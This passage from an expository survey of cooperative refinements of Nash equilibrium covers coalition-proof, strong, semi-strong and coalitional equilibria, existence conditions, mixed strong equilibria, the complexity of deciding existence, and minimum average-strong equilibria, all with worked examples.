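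Einy and Peleg instead let coalitions form only after the players have received their recommendations. A player the mediator has told to be daring expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and will not join any deviation, so the first agreement survives. Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk before receiving recommendations would already have replaced it.

### Non-existence with three players

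With three players, a pair may have a safe deviation that benefits both of them but harms the third. Such a deviation need not raise $W$, so the Nash equilibrium with the highest $W$ may not be coalition-proof.

This happens in the pairing game. If two players name each other, one gets 9, the other gets 6, and the third player gets 0. If no pair forms, everyone gets 5. A coalition-proof equilibrium must be one of the game's three pure Nash equilibria.

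| Nash equilibrium | Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 | Safe deviation | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 pair, 3 names 1 | 9, 6, 0 | 2 and 3 name each other | 0, 9, 6 |
| 2 and 3 pair, 1 names 2 | 0, 9, 6 | 3 and 1 name each other | 6, 0, 9 |
| 3 and 1 pair, 2 names 3 | 6, 0, 9 | 1 and 2 name each other | 9, 6, 0 |

Each deviation leads to the next Nash equilibrium in the table, so neither member of the new pair can gain by deviating alone. All three deviations are therefore self-enforcing, and the game has no pure coalition-proof equilibrium. Its Nash equilibria all have a total payoff of 15, so maximising $W$ does not favour any of them over the others.

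The difficulty arises because the game has no self-enforcing profile. At least when players use only pure actions, if a finite game has any self-enforcing profiles, the one with the highest $W$ is coalition-proof, because no other self-enforcing profile can give everyone more. With two players, the self-enforcing profiles are the Nash equilibria, but with three, there may be no self-enforcing profile.

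#### Games that need correlation

Moreno and Wooders give a three-player game in which a coalition-proof equilibrium exists only if players can correlate their actions. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win 1 each and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose 1 each and player 3 wins 2. The payoffs always add up to zero, so every outcome maximises welfare.

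The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the other. Players 1 and 2 can then both switch sides, which raises their payoffs from −1 to 1, the most they can get. In the third, everyone tosses a fair coin, and players 1 and 2 expect −1/2 each. If they both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and expect 0. Neither player can gain by deviating alone from any of these joint changes, so none of the three equilibria is coalition-proof.

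If players 1 and 2 share a coin toss while player 3 tosses separately, each player's expected payoff is 0. Player 3 cannot predict the shared toss, and players 1 and 2 cannot predict player 3's, so no coalition can gain by deviating. This agreement is even a strong correlated equilibrium.

#### Games in which correlation does not help

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, whether the players correlate their actions or randomise independently. If each player gets 0 instead of 5 when no pair forms, the pairing game is one example. Moreno and Wooders prove this for the same game with all payoffs divided by three, which they take from Einy and Peleg.

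One argument covers both cases. Take any distribution over profiles from which no player can gain by always choosing one fixed action. The total payoff never exceeds 15, so some pair can gain by naming each other, as in the earlier proof that the pairing game has no strong equilibrium. Suppose this pair is players 1 and 2.

- Player 1 now gets 9, the highest payoff in the game, and has no reason to leave.
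- Player 2 now gets 6 and could leave only by naming player 3. If player 3 names player 2 with probability $q$, this is worth $9q$. But player 2 could already have got $9q$ before the deviation by always naming player 3, so $9q$ is at most player 2's original payoff, which was below 6.

The agreement is therefore safe. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so no distribution is coalition-proof.

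This argument also covers coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player who deviates cannot use the mediator's recommendation. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 with a different game, adapted from Bernheim and colleagues. Three players divide five coins by each voting for a ranking of the players. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the player ranked first gets three coins and the player ranked second gets two. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

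In the proof, player 3 has the lowest expected payoff and player 2 the next lowest. They agree to vote for the ranking that puts player 2 first and player 3 second. Liu and colleagues argue that player 3 would not leave this agreement, because player 3 could gain only by voting with player 1, which would already have been profitable.

This step can fail if player 1 sometimes votes for the pair's ranking too. Suppose player 1 does so half the time and otherwise votes for a ranking with player 3 first. If player 3 switches to that second ranking, player 3 gets 3 coins half the time and still gets 2 the other half, because players 1 and 2 then agree. The average is 2.5, so player 3 gains by breaking the pair's agreement. Player 1 can vote like this in a coarse correlated equilibrium where players 2 and 3 always agree, because player 1's vote then makes no difference. The proof is incomplete,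 but the pairing game shows that the general conclusion is correct.

### Eliminating dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if the player has another action, or a mixture of actions, that is better whatever the other players do. Removing all such actions may make others dominated, and these can be removed in turn until no dominated actions are left. Moreno and Wooders prove that an agreement is coalition-proof if it uses only the surviving actions and every player likes it at least as much as any other agreement that uses only those actions.

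This is because a safe deviation by two or more players never uses an eliminated action. Suppose one did, and consider which of the actions then in use was eliminated first. The others all survive at least until that round, so the player taking this action could gain by switching to whatever dominates it, and the deviation would not be safe. Every safe deviation by a group therefore uses only surviving actions, and among these the original agreement is already best for everyone. A single player cannot gain either, because at least one of a player's best replies to surviving actions always survives.

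This lets the welfare argument apply again, but only to the smaller set of surviving profiles. The players' interests may conflict over the game as a whole, as long as they agree on which surviving profile is best. If only one profile survives, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

#### Strategic complements

The result applies to many games with strategic complements, in which players' actions are ordered from low to high and a higher action becomes more attractive when others choose higher ones. Moreno and Wooders report two results by Milgrom and Roberts for these games:

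- If there is only one Nash equilibrium, it is coalition-proof.
- If players always benefit when others choose higher actions, the highest Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. If they are always harmed, the lowest one is.

In a finite game of this kind, every surviving action lies between the lowest and highest Nash equilibria. Suppose higher actions benefit the other players. If a player's opponents move up from any surviving profile to their actions in the highest equilibrium, the player gains or does equally well. The player's own equilibrium action is a best reply to those actions, so switching to it cannot make the player worse off. The highest equilibrium is therefore the best surviving profile for everyone.

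For example, suppose three partners each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. If the other two partners' efforts add up to $m$, a partner's payoff is $2m$ for an effort of 0, $3m - 1$ for an effort of 1 and $4m - 6$ for an effort of 2.

| Effort by all three partners | Payoff each | Best payoff from deviating alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |

Since $m$ is at most 4, an effort of 1 is always better than an effort of 2. That leaves efforts of 0 and 1, and of the surviving profiles, everyone does best when all three choose 1. This is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. It is not strong, because all three partners would gain by moving together to 2, where they get 10 each. It is still coalition-proof, because any one of them could then get 11 by cutting back to 1. The game has no strong equilibrium, and its coalition-proof equilibrium has half the maximum welfare.

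### Games without spillovers

In a game without spillovers, a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on who else makes the same choice. In *Equivalence of strong and coalition-proof Nash equilibria in games without spillovers*, Weber, Le Breton and Konishi (1997) identify games of this kind in which the sets of strong and coalition-proof equilibria are the same.

In crowding games, for example, a Nash equilibrium that is not strong is not coalition-proof either. As shown earlier, if a coalition profitably leaves a Nash equilibrium of such a game, its members only exchange places, so nobody else is affected and the new profile is also a Nash equilibrium. If some of the members can then gain by exchanging places again, they can do so without hurting the rest. These exchanges must eventually stop, since each one helps some players and harms none. The coalition could have moved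 directly to the final profile, from which no part of it can gain, so the original equilibrium has a safe and profitable deviation.

The absence of spillovers does not by itself make every coalition-proof equilibrium strong. In the earlier two-player game in which a tie is worth −2 at option $a$ and 4 at option $b$, a player's payoff from an option depends only on who shares it. But the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both players choosing $a$ is coalition-proof but not strong. In a crowding game, sharing a facility never benefits a player, whereas here sharing an option hurts at $a$ and helps at $b$.

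### Semi-strong equilibrium

Some equilibrium concepts lie between strong and coalition-proof equilibrium. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, compares them by the deviations each takes into account. The table orders them from most to least demanding.

| Equilibrium | Group deviations that count |
|---|---|
| Strong | All profitable ones |
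| Near-strong | Those from which no member would gain by returning alone to their old action |
| Semi-strong | Those from which no member would gain by any further move alone |
| Coalition-proof | Those from which no part of the group has a further safe deviation |
| Nash | None |

A semi-strong equilibrium is a profile from which no coalition can profitably move to a Nash equilibrium of its reduced game. Every safe deviation leads to such a Nash equilibrium, so a semi-strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof.

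The two concepts treat pairs in the same way, because only a single member could leave a pair's agreement. They can differ when three or more players deviate. Suppose the original pairing game goes ahead only if all three players agree to take part, and otherwise everyone gets −1. If all three refuse, no single player or pair can change the outcome. All three would be better off taking part, since the lowest payoff in the pairing game is 0. But every outcome of that game allows a safe deviation by one or two players, so the three have no safe agreement to move to.

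Refusing is therefore coalition-proof, even though it gives everyone the lowest payoff in the game. It is not semi-strong, because all three players could move to one of the Nash equilibria of the pairing game. Semi-strong equilibrium thus excludes refusing because of a deviation that two of the players would immediately abandon.

Moreno and Wooders give a similar example with correlated agreements. Three players can arrange for one of them to get 2 while the others get 0, and by randomising who gets the 2 they could average 2/3 each. But whenever one player is due to get 2, the other two can defect and get 1 each, while the first player loses 2. An agreement that gives all three players 0 is coalition-proof because two players could defect in this way from any better one.

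#### Strategic substitutes

Coalition-proofness can also be too weak to narrow down the Nash equilibria. Shinohara studies games with strategic substitutes, in which players never raise their own actions when others raise theirs. A single number summarises the others' actions, and an increase in it either never hurts any player or never helps any player. Examples include firms choosing how much to produce and people contributing to a public good. Every pure Nash equilibrium of these games is semi-strong, and therefore coalition-proof.

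Suppose several competing firms switch from their Nash equilibrium outputs to new ones that are best replies to one another, and all of them earn more.

1. Each firm was already making its best reply, so it can earn more only if its rivals' total output has fallen.
2. At least one of the deviating firms must therefore have reduced its output.
3. But that firm's rivals now produce less, so its best reply is at least as high as before, which is a contradiction.

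Suppose three firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 3 units, they are at a Nash equilibrium and earn 9 each. They could earn 12 each if each produced 2 units, but any one of them could then raise its output to 4 and earn 16. The Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof but not strong.

Near-strong equilibrium can sometimes rule out more outcomes than semi-strong equilibrium. In a two-player example from Shinohara, both players choose 5 at a Nash equilibrium and get 6 each. If both switch to 0, each gets 10. A player who then went back to 5 alone would get about 9.89, but one who moved alone to 5.6 would get about 10.02. The joint deviation therefore counts against a near-strong equilibrium but not against a semi-strong one. Shinohara argues that a self-enforcing agreement must at least withstand every move by a single member, so it is doubtful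 that the players would carry out this deviation.

### Recruiting outsiders

The definition of a safe deviation covers only further deviations by part of the original group. It excludes those that the group's members make with an outsider, although nothing about a non-binding agreement prevents them.

In the pairing game, when player 2 leaves player 1 for player 3, the definition treats the deviation as safe because neither member of the new pair can gain by leaving alone. But player 3 can then leave player 2 for player 1, and player 2 ends up with nothing. Expecting this, player 2 may do better to stay with player 1, so the original profile could be more stable than the definition implies.

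The restriction can also make a deviation seem less stable than it is. A group may reject an agreement to deviate because two of its members would later break it, even if an outsider would then draw one of those two away. If the two expect this, they may keep the agreement. Allowing outsiders to join could therefore either add or remove equilibria.

One defence of the restriction is that deviations are planned in secret. If a group makes its plan in private just before everyone acts, outsiders still expect the original profile, and only the members know enough to plan a further change. This is plausible when communication ends early or takes place within closed groups, but less so when everyone can keep talking, since a member willing to betray the group has reason to contact an outsider.

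The restriction also ensures that the recursion ends, because each further deviation involves a strictly smaller group. The last possible group is a single player, whose best action is easy to define. If outsiders could join, the groups would not have to shrink, and the chain of deviations might never end. In the pairing game, it would go from one pair to the next forever. Deciding which of these deviations is safe would require assumptions about how far ahead the players look and what they expect to happen in a cycle, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

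## Mixed strategies and the search for a general existence theorem

Nash's existence theorem for mixed strategies does not extend to strong equilibrium, because the Prisoner's Dilemma and the pairing game have no strong equilibrium even when players randomise. An existence theorem therefore needs extra conditions. *Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria* (2025) still describes the field as having existence results for specific kinds of game but no general theorem.

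### Why Nash's proof does not extend to coalitions

One version of Nash's proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem:

1. Take any mixed profile $x$ and find each player's best replies to the others. Any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so these sets are convex.
2. Choose one best reply for each player and combine them into a new profile $z$. Different choices give a set of possible profiles $z$ for each $x$.
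3. By Kakutani's theorem, some profile $x$ belongs to its own set. Everyone is then already playing a best reply.

Step 2 works because each player's strategy has to satisfy only that player. But in a three-player game, player 1 belongs to four coalitions, $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$. These may require different strategies from player 1, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best strategy for a player alone differs from the best one for the pair. If they do, no single profile $z$ is a best reply for every coalition.

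Even with a single coalition, Kakutani's theorem may not apply, because the coalition's best joint replies may not form a convex set. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is a best joint reply, and so is both choosing right. At the midpoint of these two profiles, each player independently chooses left or right with equal probability, which lowers the expected payoff to 1/2. The midpoint is therefore not a best joint reply.

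A shared coin toss would solve this second problem but not the first. Some profile always minimises the coalitions' gains, but that minimum may not be zero.

### Weighted welfare for each coalition

Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, give conditions under which a fixed-point argument does prove that a strong equilibrium exists. They assume that each player chooses from a compact convex set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, and that payoffs are continuous and concave. Concavity means that the average of two strategy profiles gives each player at least the average of that player's payoffs from the two profiles.

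The third condition is coalition consistency. Each coalition $S$ must have non-negative weights $w_i^S$ for its members, not all zero, such that for every profile $x$ there is a single profile $z$ with

$$z_S \text{ maximising } \sum_{i \in S} w_i^S\, u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) \text{ over } y_S, \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

The profile $z$ must give every coalition its highest weighted welfare when the players outside that coalition stay at $x$. Concavity makes the set of suitable profiles $z$ convex, and Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile $x$ for which $z = x$ is suitable. At this profile, no coalition can raise its weighted welfare. A deviation that raised every member's payoff would also raise the coalition's weighted welfare, so the profile is a strong equilibrium.

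The last step applies the welfare argument for common-interest games to each coalition separately. Outsiders' losses do not matter, because a coalition's weighted welfare leaves them out. The difficulty is that one profile has to maximise every coalition's weighted welfare at once, which with three players means seven functions instead of the single function $W$.

For example, suppose two neighbours each put some effort into keeping a river clean. An effort of $x_i$ costs player $i$ an amount $x_i^2$ and is worth $x_i$ to the other player:

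$$u_1 = x_2 - x_1^2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 - x_2^2.$$

The law sets a minimum effort for each player, and the maximum is 2. Each player alone would choose the minimum. With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the pair would choose

$$x_1 = \frac{w_2}{2w_1}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{w_1}{2w_2},$$

or the nearest efforts allowed. Suppose the minimum is 1/4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1's payoff counts twice as much as player 2's, the pair's best efforts are also 1/4 and 1. Coalition consistency holds, and these efforts are a strong equilibrium.

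They do not maximise $W$, however. With equal weights, maximising $W$ would require the pair to choose 1/2 and 1, which would raise the total payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The pair would not make this change because player 1 would lose from it.

If both minimums are 0, each player acting alone chooses zero effort, and both get 0. Both would get 1/4 if each chose an effort of 1/2, so there is no strong equilibrium. Coalition consistency fails because the pair would choose a positive effort for at least one player, whatever the weights.

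#### Checking only the equilibrium

Coalition consistency is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail even in a common-interest game. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and both get $-(x_1 - x_2)^2 - x_2^2$. The welfare maximiser is $(0, 0)$, which is a strong equilibrium. Starting from $(1, 1)$, player 1 alone would stay at 1, whereas the pair would move to $(0, 0)$, so no single profile $z$ works for both coalitions. The welfare argument avoids this problem because it involves only deviations from the maximiser.

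*Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria* shows that, for two players with concave payoffs, a Nash equilibrium is strong if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two payoffs, with non-negative weights that are not both zero. This test applies only at the equilibrium itself, so $(0, 0)$ passes.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for any number of players, namely that every coalition contains a member who already gets the most the coalition could give them. That member cannot gain, so the coalition has no profitable deviation. The strong equilibrium in the river example does not meet this condition, because each player would benefit if the other made more effort.

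*Variational inequalities, Ky Fan minimax inequality, and strong nash equilibria* (Liu, 2024) extends Nessah and Tian's theorem to generalised games, in which a player's available strategies may depend on what others choose.

#### Why finite games often fall outside the theorem

The mixed strategies of a finite game form compact convex sets, and expected payoffs are continuous, but they need not be concave when several players' probabilities change at once. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, which is enough for Nash's proof. When a coalition deviates, however, its members' probabilities can all change, and expected payoffs depend on the products of those probabilities. In the game of choosing left or right, the payoff is 1 at two profiles but only 1/2 halfway between them, so it is not concave.

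Concavity would not be enough by itself. Suppose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 4 each instead of 3. If the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected payoffs are

$$u_1 = 1 - p + 4q, \qquad u_2 = 1 - q + 4p.$$

These are linear and therefore concave. Each player alone would choose a probability of 0. The pair would also choose 0 for both players only if the weights satisfied $w_1 \ge 4w_2$ and $w_2 \ge 4w_1$, which is impossible unless both weights are zero.

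In *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, Kapron and Samieefar (2024) call payoffs multi-concave if they are concave in the strategies of several players jointly. They classify the search for approximate $k$-strong equilibria of such games, for a fixed $k$, as PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Multi-concavity alone cannot guarantee that an approximate $k$-strong equilibrium exists, because the modified Prisoner's Dilemma has multi-concave payoffs but not even an approximate 2-strong equilibrium.

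### Allowing only some coalitions

Some coalitions are unlikely to form, such as one between far-left and far-right parties. *Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (Laraki, 2014) therefore fixes a list of permitted coalitions in advance. A coalitional equilibrium is a profile from which no permitted coalition has a profitable deviation. This is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains every coalition.

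Laraki proves that a coalitional equilibrium exists if strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are continuous, and the game meets one further condition. When strategies are finite lists of numbers, the condition is that no profile $s$ is an average of profiles that permitted coalitions can reach by deviating from $s$, where each deviation gives every member of the deviating coalition at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ more.

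If only single players may deviate, this is the usual requirement for a Nash equilibrium. Suppose $s$ were an average of profiles that each differ from $s$ in one player's strategy. The differences in each player's strategy would have to cancel out, so $s_i$ would be an average of strategies that player $i$ prefers to $s_i$. That cannot happen if every mixture of better strategies is also better.

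The same reasoning works for larger coalitions if no two of them share a member and payoffs are concave in each coalition's joint strategy. Each coalition then acts much like a single player. When coalitions overlap, their deviations can cancel out in a new way. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate with probability 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

| Deviating coalition | New $p, q$ | New payoff of each member |
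|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0, 1/2 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 1/2, 0 | 3 |
| Both players | 1, 1 | 4 |

All three deviations are profitable, and the three new profiles average to the original one. Laraki's condition therefore fails when every coalition may deviate. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if only single players may deviate, and mutual cooperation is one if only the pair may.

#### Balanced games

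Laraki relates this condition to an earlier one used by Ichiishi, who proved that balanced games have strong equilibria. A family of coalitions is balanced if each coalition can be given a non-negative weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. For example, the three pairs in a three-player game form a balanced family, with a weight of 1/2 each.

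The test for whether a game is balanced starts with a target payoff for each player and, for each coalition in the family, a profile that gives all its members more than their targets. Each player then mixes their strategies from the profiles of the coalitions they belong to, in proportion to the weights. In a balanced game, the resulting profile must give every player more than their target.

The original pairing game fails this test. Each pair can guarantee its members at least 6, so the targets can all be 5.9. With mixing weights of 1/2, each player is equally likely to name either of the others and gets only 5 on average.

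A game can have a strong equilibrium without being balanced. As shown earlier, if each player in the pairing game gets 6 when no pair forms, one pure profile is a strong equilibrium. But the same mixture gives each player only 5.25, so the game is still not balanced. Laraki shows that a close variant of balancedness implies the condition for coalitional equilibrium, whichever coalitions are permitted.

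### Mixed strong equilibria in two-player games

Although these conditions are hard to meet, randomising can create a strong equilibrium in some games. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm give the following example in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **$b$** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **$c$** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

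Both players choosing $c$ is the only pure Nash equilibrium. No other cell is better for both, so no pure deviation benefits every player who deviates. But if each player tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$, they get 2.5 each, so the equilibrium is not strong when coalitions may randomise.

The coin-tossing profile is a strong equilibrium. Neither player gains by deviating alone, and the total payoff never exceeds 5, so they cannot both get more than 2.5.

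Four pure profiles also have a total of 5, but none is a Nash equilibrium because the player who gets 0 would switch. *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* (2017) notes that some pure profile always attains the highest weighted welfare that independent mixed strategies can achieve. Randomising therefore cannot raise the maximum of $W$, but in this game it makes a welfare-maximising outcome stable.

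#### The straight-line theorem

The payoff pairs (5, 0) and (0, 5) lie on a downward-sloping straight line. Braggion and colleagues prove that if both players randomise at a strong equilibrium, all the payoff pairs that can occur there lie on one straight line, which may slope downwards or be horizontal or vertical. Payoffs from actions the players never use, such as $c$ in this example, can lie elsewhere.

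Players who randomise in equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they use, so each can move a small probability $\delta$ from one to another without changing their own expected payoff. Suppose each player has a shift of this kind that helps the other. If both make their shifts, each gains an amount proportional to $\delta$. The interaction between the two shifts is only proportional to $\delta^2$, so both players gain overall when $\delta$ is small.

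At a strong equilibrium, therefore, at least one player cannot help the other in this way. Braggion and colleagues show that if only one player can, that player's payoff is the same in every outcome that can occur, so the line is horizontal or vertical.

If neither player can help the other, we can subtract each player's equilibrium payoff from all of that player's payoffs, so that both get 0 at the equilibrium.

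1. Fix player 1 at any action they use, and let player 2 randomise as before. Both players still get 0 on average. Player 1 is indifferent between these actions, and player 1's choice does not affect player 2's expected payoff.
2. The point (0, 0) is therefore a weighted average of the payoff pairs in that row. If these pairs did not lie on a line through (0, 0), the point would be inside the polygon they form. Player 2 could then adjust the probabilities to make both payoffs positive.
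3. Each row's payoff pairs must therefore lie on a line through (0, 0), and this line cannot slope upwards. The same is true of each column.
4. If different rows were on different lines, some mixture of their outcomes would again benefit both players. All the pairs are therefore on the same line.

Unless the line is horizontal or vertical, games with this alignment are essentially zero-sum on the actions players use, once payoffs are rescaled.

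A small change in one payoff can destroy the strong equilibrium. In the example above, suppose the payoffs when both players choose $a$ are (5, 0.2) instead of (5, 0). The mixed equilibrium on $a$ and $b$ now gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.5 and player 2 about 2.551. Both do better if player 1 always chooses $a$ and player 2 chooses $a$ with probability 0.505, which gives them 2.525 and 2.576. The same joint deviation also improves on the other two Nash equilibria, which give each player at most 1, so the game no longer has a strong equilibrium.

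This is why two-player games with a properly mixed strong equilibrium have measure zero. A game with all its payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Strong equilibria in which only one player randomises are just as rare, because that player must get exactly the same payoff from two different pure outcomes.

### More than two players

Braggion and colleagues prove that the measure-zero result holds for any number of players and applies even to 2-strong equilibria. Dubey's earlier result covered only fully strong equilibria but allowed more general payoff functions.

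The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Let $r_i$ be the number of actions that player $i$ uses, and let player $n$ use the most, with $r_n \ge 2$. In the main case, the argument about favours applies to every pair that includes player $n$. Player $n$'s choice among these actions then cannot affect anyone's expected payoff. This gives $n$ equations for each of the $r_n$ actions, or $n r_n$ in total. The unknowns are the other players' probabilities and the $n$ equilibrium payoffs:

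$$(r_1 - 1) + \dots + (r_{n-1} - 1) + n.$$

There are at least $r_n - 1$ more equations than unknowns. For example, three players who each use two actions give six equations and five unknowns, so the game's payoffs must happen to satisfy the extra equation. A separate count covers the case in which one member of a pair cannot help the other.

The straight-line pattern itself does not extend to three players. Braggion and colleagues give an example in which each player chooses heads or tails:

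- If all three match, player 1 gets 2.
- If player 2 alone differs, player 2 gets 2.
- If player 1 alone differs, player 3 gets 2.
- If player 3 alone differs, nobody gets anything.

All other payoffs are 0. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player gets 1/2 on average. With probability 1/4 nobody gets anything, which is worse for everyone than the average. A mixed strong equilibrium with two players cannot produce an outcome that is worse for both players than their average payoffs.

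The coin-tossing profile is nevertheless strong. If two players deviate while the third keeps tossing a fair coin, their expected payoffs always add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. To check all three together, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how far players 1, 2 and 3 favour heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. They all gain only if

$$ab + ac + bc > 0, \quad ac - ab - bc > 0, \quad bc - ab - ac > 0.$$

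Adding these inequalities in pairs gives $ac > 0$, $bc > 0$ and $ab < 0$. The first two imply that $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, which contradicts the third.

The equilibrium is strong only because the players must randomise independently. A mediator who chose with equal probability among three outcomes, each won by a different player, would give everyone an expected payoff of 2/3.

### Searching for pure strong equilibria

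A property is generic if the games that lack it have measure zero. In a generic game, any strong equilibrium is pure, so a search only has to cover the finite list of pure profiles. It still has to test each one against mixed deviations, as the three-by-three example shows.

Gatti and colleagues prove that this test takes polynomial time when the number of players is fixed. A coalition has infinitely many mixed deviations, but if it has a profitable one, it also has one in which no member uses more actions than the coalition has members. An algorithm can therefore check, for each small set of actions, whether some choice of probabilities benefits every member.

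For two players, Braggion and colleagues turn this into a complete search method. It first checks every pure Nash equilibrium for efficiency. It goes through the possible combinations of actions only if none of these equilibria is strong and some of the payoffs have the alignment or ties needed for a mixed strong equilibrium. This step can take exponential time, but small random changes to the payoffs make it unnecessary with probability 1. Such changes probably do not make it easy to find an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Braggion and colleagues leave open whether a similar method exists for three or more players, where no geometric test is known.

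Gatti and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They generated 20 two-player games from each of 14 standard classes, with 50 actions per player. Every game that had a strong equilibrium had a pure one. About 45% of the games with random payoffs had a strong equilibrium, as did all the minimum-effort games but none of the traveller's dilemmas. Mixed strong equilibria appeared only in wars of attrition, in 35% of them. To test their algorithm on harder problems, they had to write a new generator for games whose only strong equilibrium is mixed.

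However, a measure-zero result may not apply to games with a deliberate structure. Zero-sum games and games with many equal payoffs, for example, are rare in the space of all games but common in theory and applications.

### The complexity of deciding existence

Because of the exceptional games, deciding whether a two-player game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, even when the game is symmetric. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

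The certificate can be the equilibrium itself. Once the actions each player uses are known, the conditions for a two-player Nash equilibrium are linear, so the probabilities can be fractions of polynomial length. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric two-player game has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. Their construction turns a logical formula into a game that has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

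Gatti and colleagues concluded that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of players, because checking a given profile is easy. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, point out an error in this reasoning. With three or more players, an equilibrium may have no short certificate, because its probabilities may be irrational or fractions with exponentially many digits. They give a three-player zero-sum game with two actions per player. In its only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first action with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{6}$.

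They prove that with three players the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals ($\exists\mathbb{R}$). A problem is in this class if an efficient algorithm can convert it into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. The solutions may all be irrational, as they are for $x^2 = 2$. Every problem in NP is in $\exists\mathbb{R}$, and every problem in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists strong equilibrium among the complete problems.

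To prove hardness, Berthelsen and Hansen convert a system of equations into a three-player game.

1. Players 2 and 3 each choose a variable. The probabilities with which they do so serve as the values of the variables.
2. Player 1 chooses an equation and guesses whether its left side is above or below zero. A correct guess benefits player 1 at the expense of the others. If the values solve every equation, everyone expects 0 whatever player 1 does.
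3. Each player can also opt out. If all three do, they get −1 each. This is always a Nash equilibrium but never a strong one, because they could all get 0 by playing the original game.

If the system has no solution, everyone opting out is the only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no strong equilibrium. If it has a solution, players 2 and 3 can use the values from that solution while player 1 randomises evenly over all equations and guesses. Nobody can then gain without someone opting out, and any outcome with an opt-out gives at least one player a negative payoff. Berthelsen and Hansen show that this profile is a strong equilibrium. The constructed game is not zero-sum, and they leave open how hard the problem is for three-player zero-sum games.

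These results assume that the input lists every player's payoff at every profile. With such a list, an algorithm can easily find any pure profile that resists all pure deviations by comparing every pair of profiles. But the list grows exponentially with the number of players. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) studies games with a shorter description, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Deciding whether such a game has a pure strong equilibrium is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which covers questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that every $y$ passes a given test?" Here $x$ is a profile and $y$ is a possible deviation from it. Deciding whether the game has a pure Nash equilibrium is easier.

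## What can be had when no strong equilibrium exists

A game without a strong equilibrium still has outcomes that coalitions gain little by leaving. Finding them requires measuring a coalition's gain, most simply by adding up its members' payoffs.

### Coalitions that can share gains

A profile $s$ is a sum-strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise its total payoff:

$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) \le \sum_{i \in S} u_i(s) \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ and every } t_S.$$

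As noted earlier, this is the right test for coalitions whose members can compensate one another, and only a welfare maximiser can pass it.

A welfare-maximising outcome need not be a strong or coalition-proof equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is neither, because a player who defects alone gains 2. In a common-interest game, the welfare-maximising outcome is always both, because no deviation from it benefits any member of the deviating coalition.

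Every sum-strong equilibrium is strictly strong, and therefore strong. Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, shows that strong and sum-strong equilibria coincide when players choose how much to pay towards shared resources. The payments work as transfers, so if a coalition can lower its total cost, its members can rearrange their payments so that each pays less. In every strong equilibrium, the players together pay the cost of a social optimum.

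### The minimum average-strong equilibrium

Outside such special cases, sum-strong equilibria are even rarer than strong ones. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the outcome at which coalitions have the least to gain. For a distribution $\pi$ over profiles, let

$$g(\pi) = \max_{S,\, t_S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) - u_i(s)\big]$$

be the largest average gain per member that any coalition can achieve. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a distribution that makes $g(\pi)$ as small as possible. As in a coarse correlated equilibrium, a coalition has to choose its deviation without using the mediator's recommendations.

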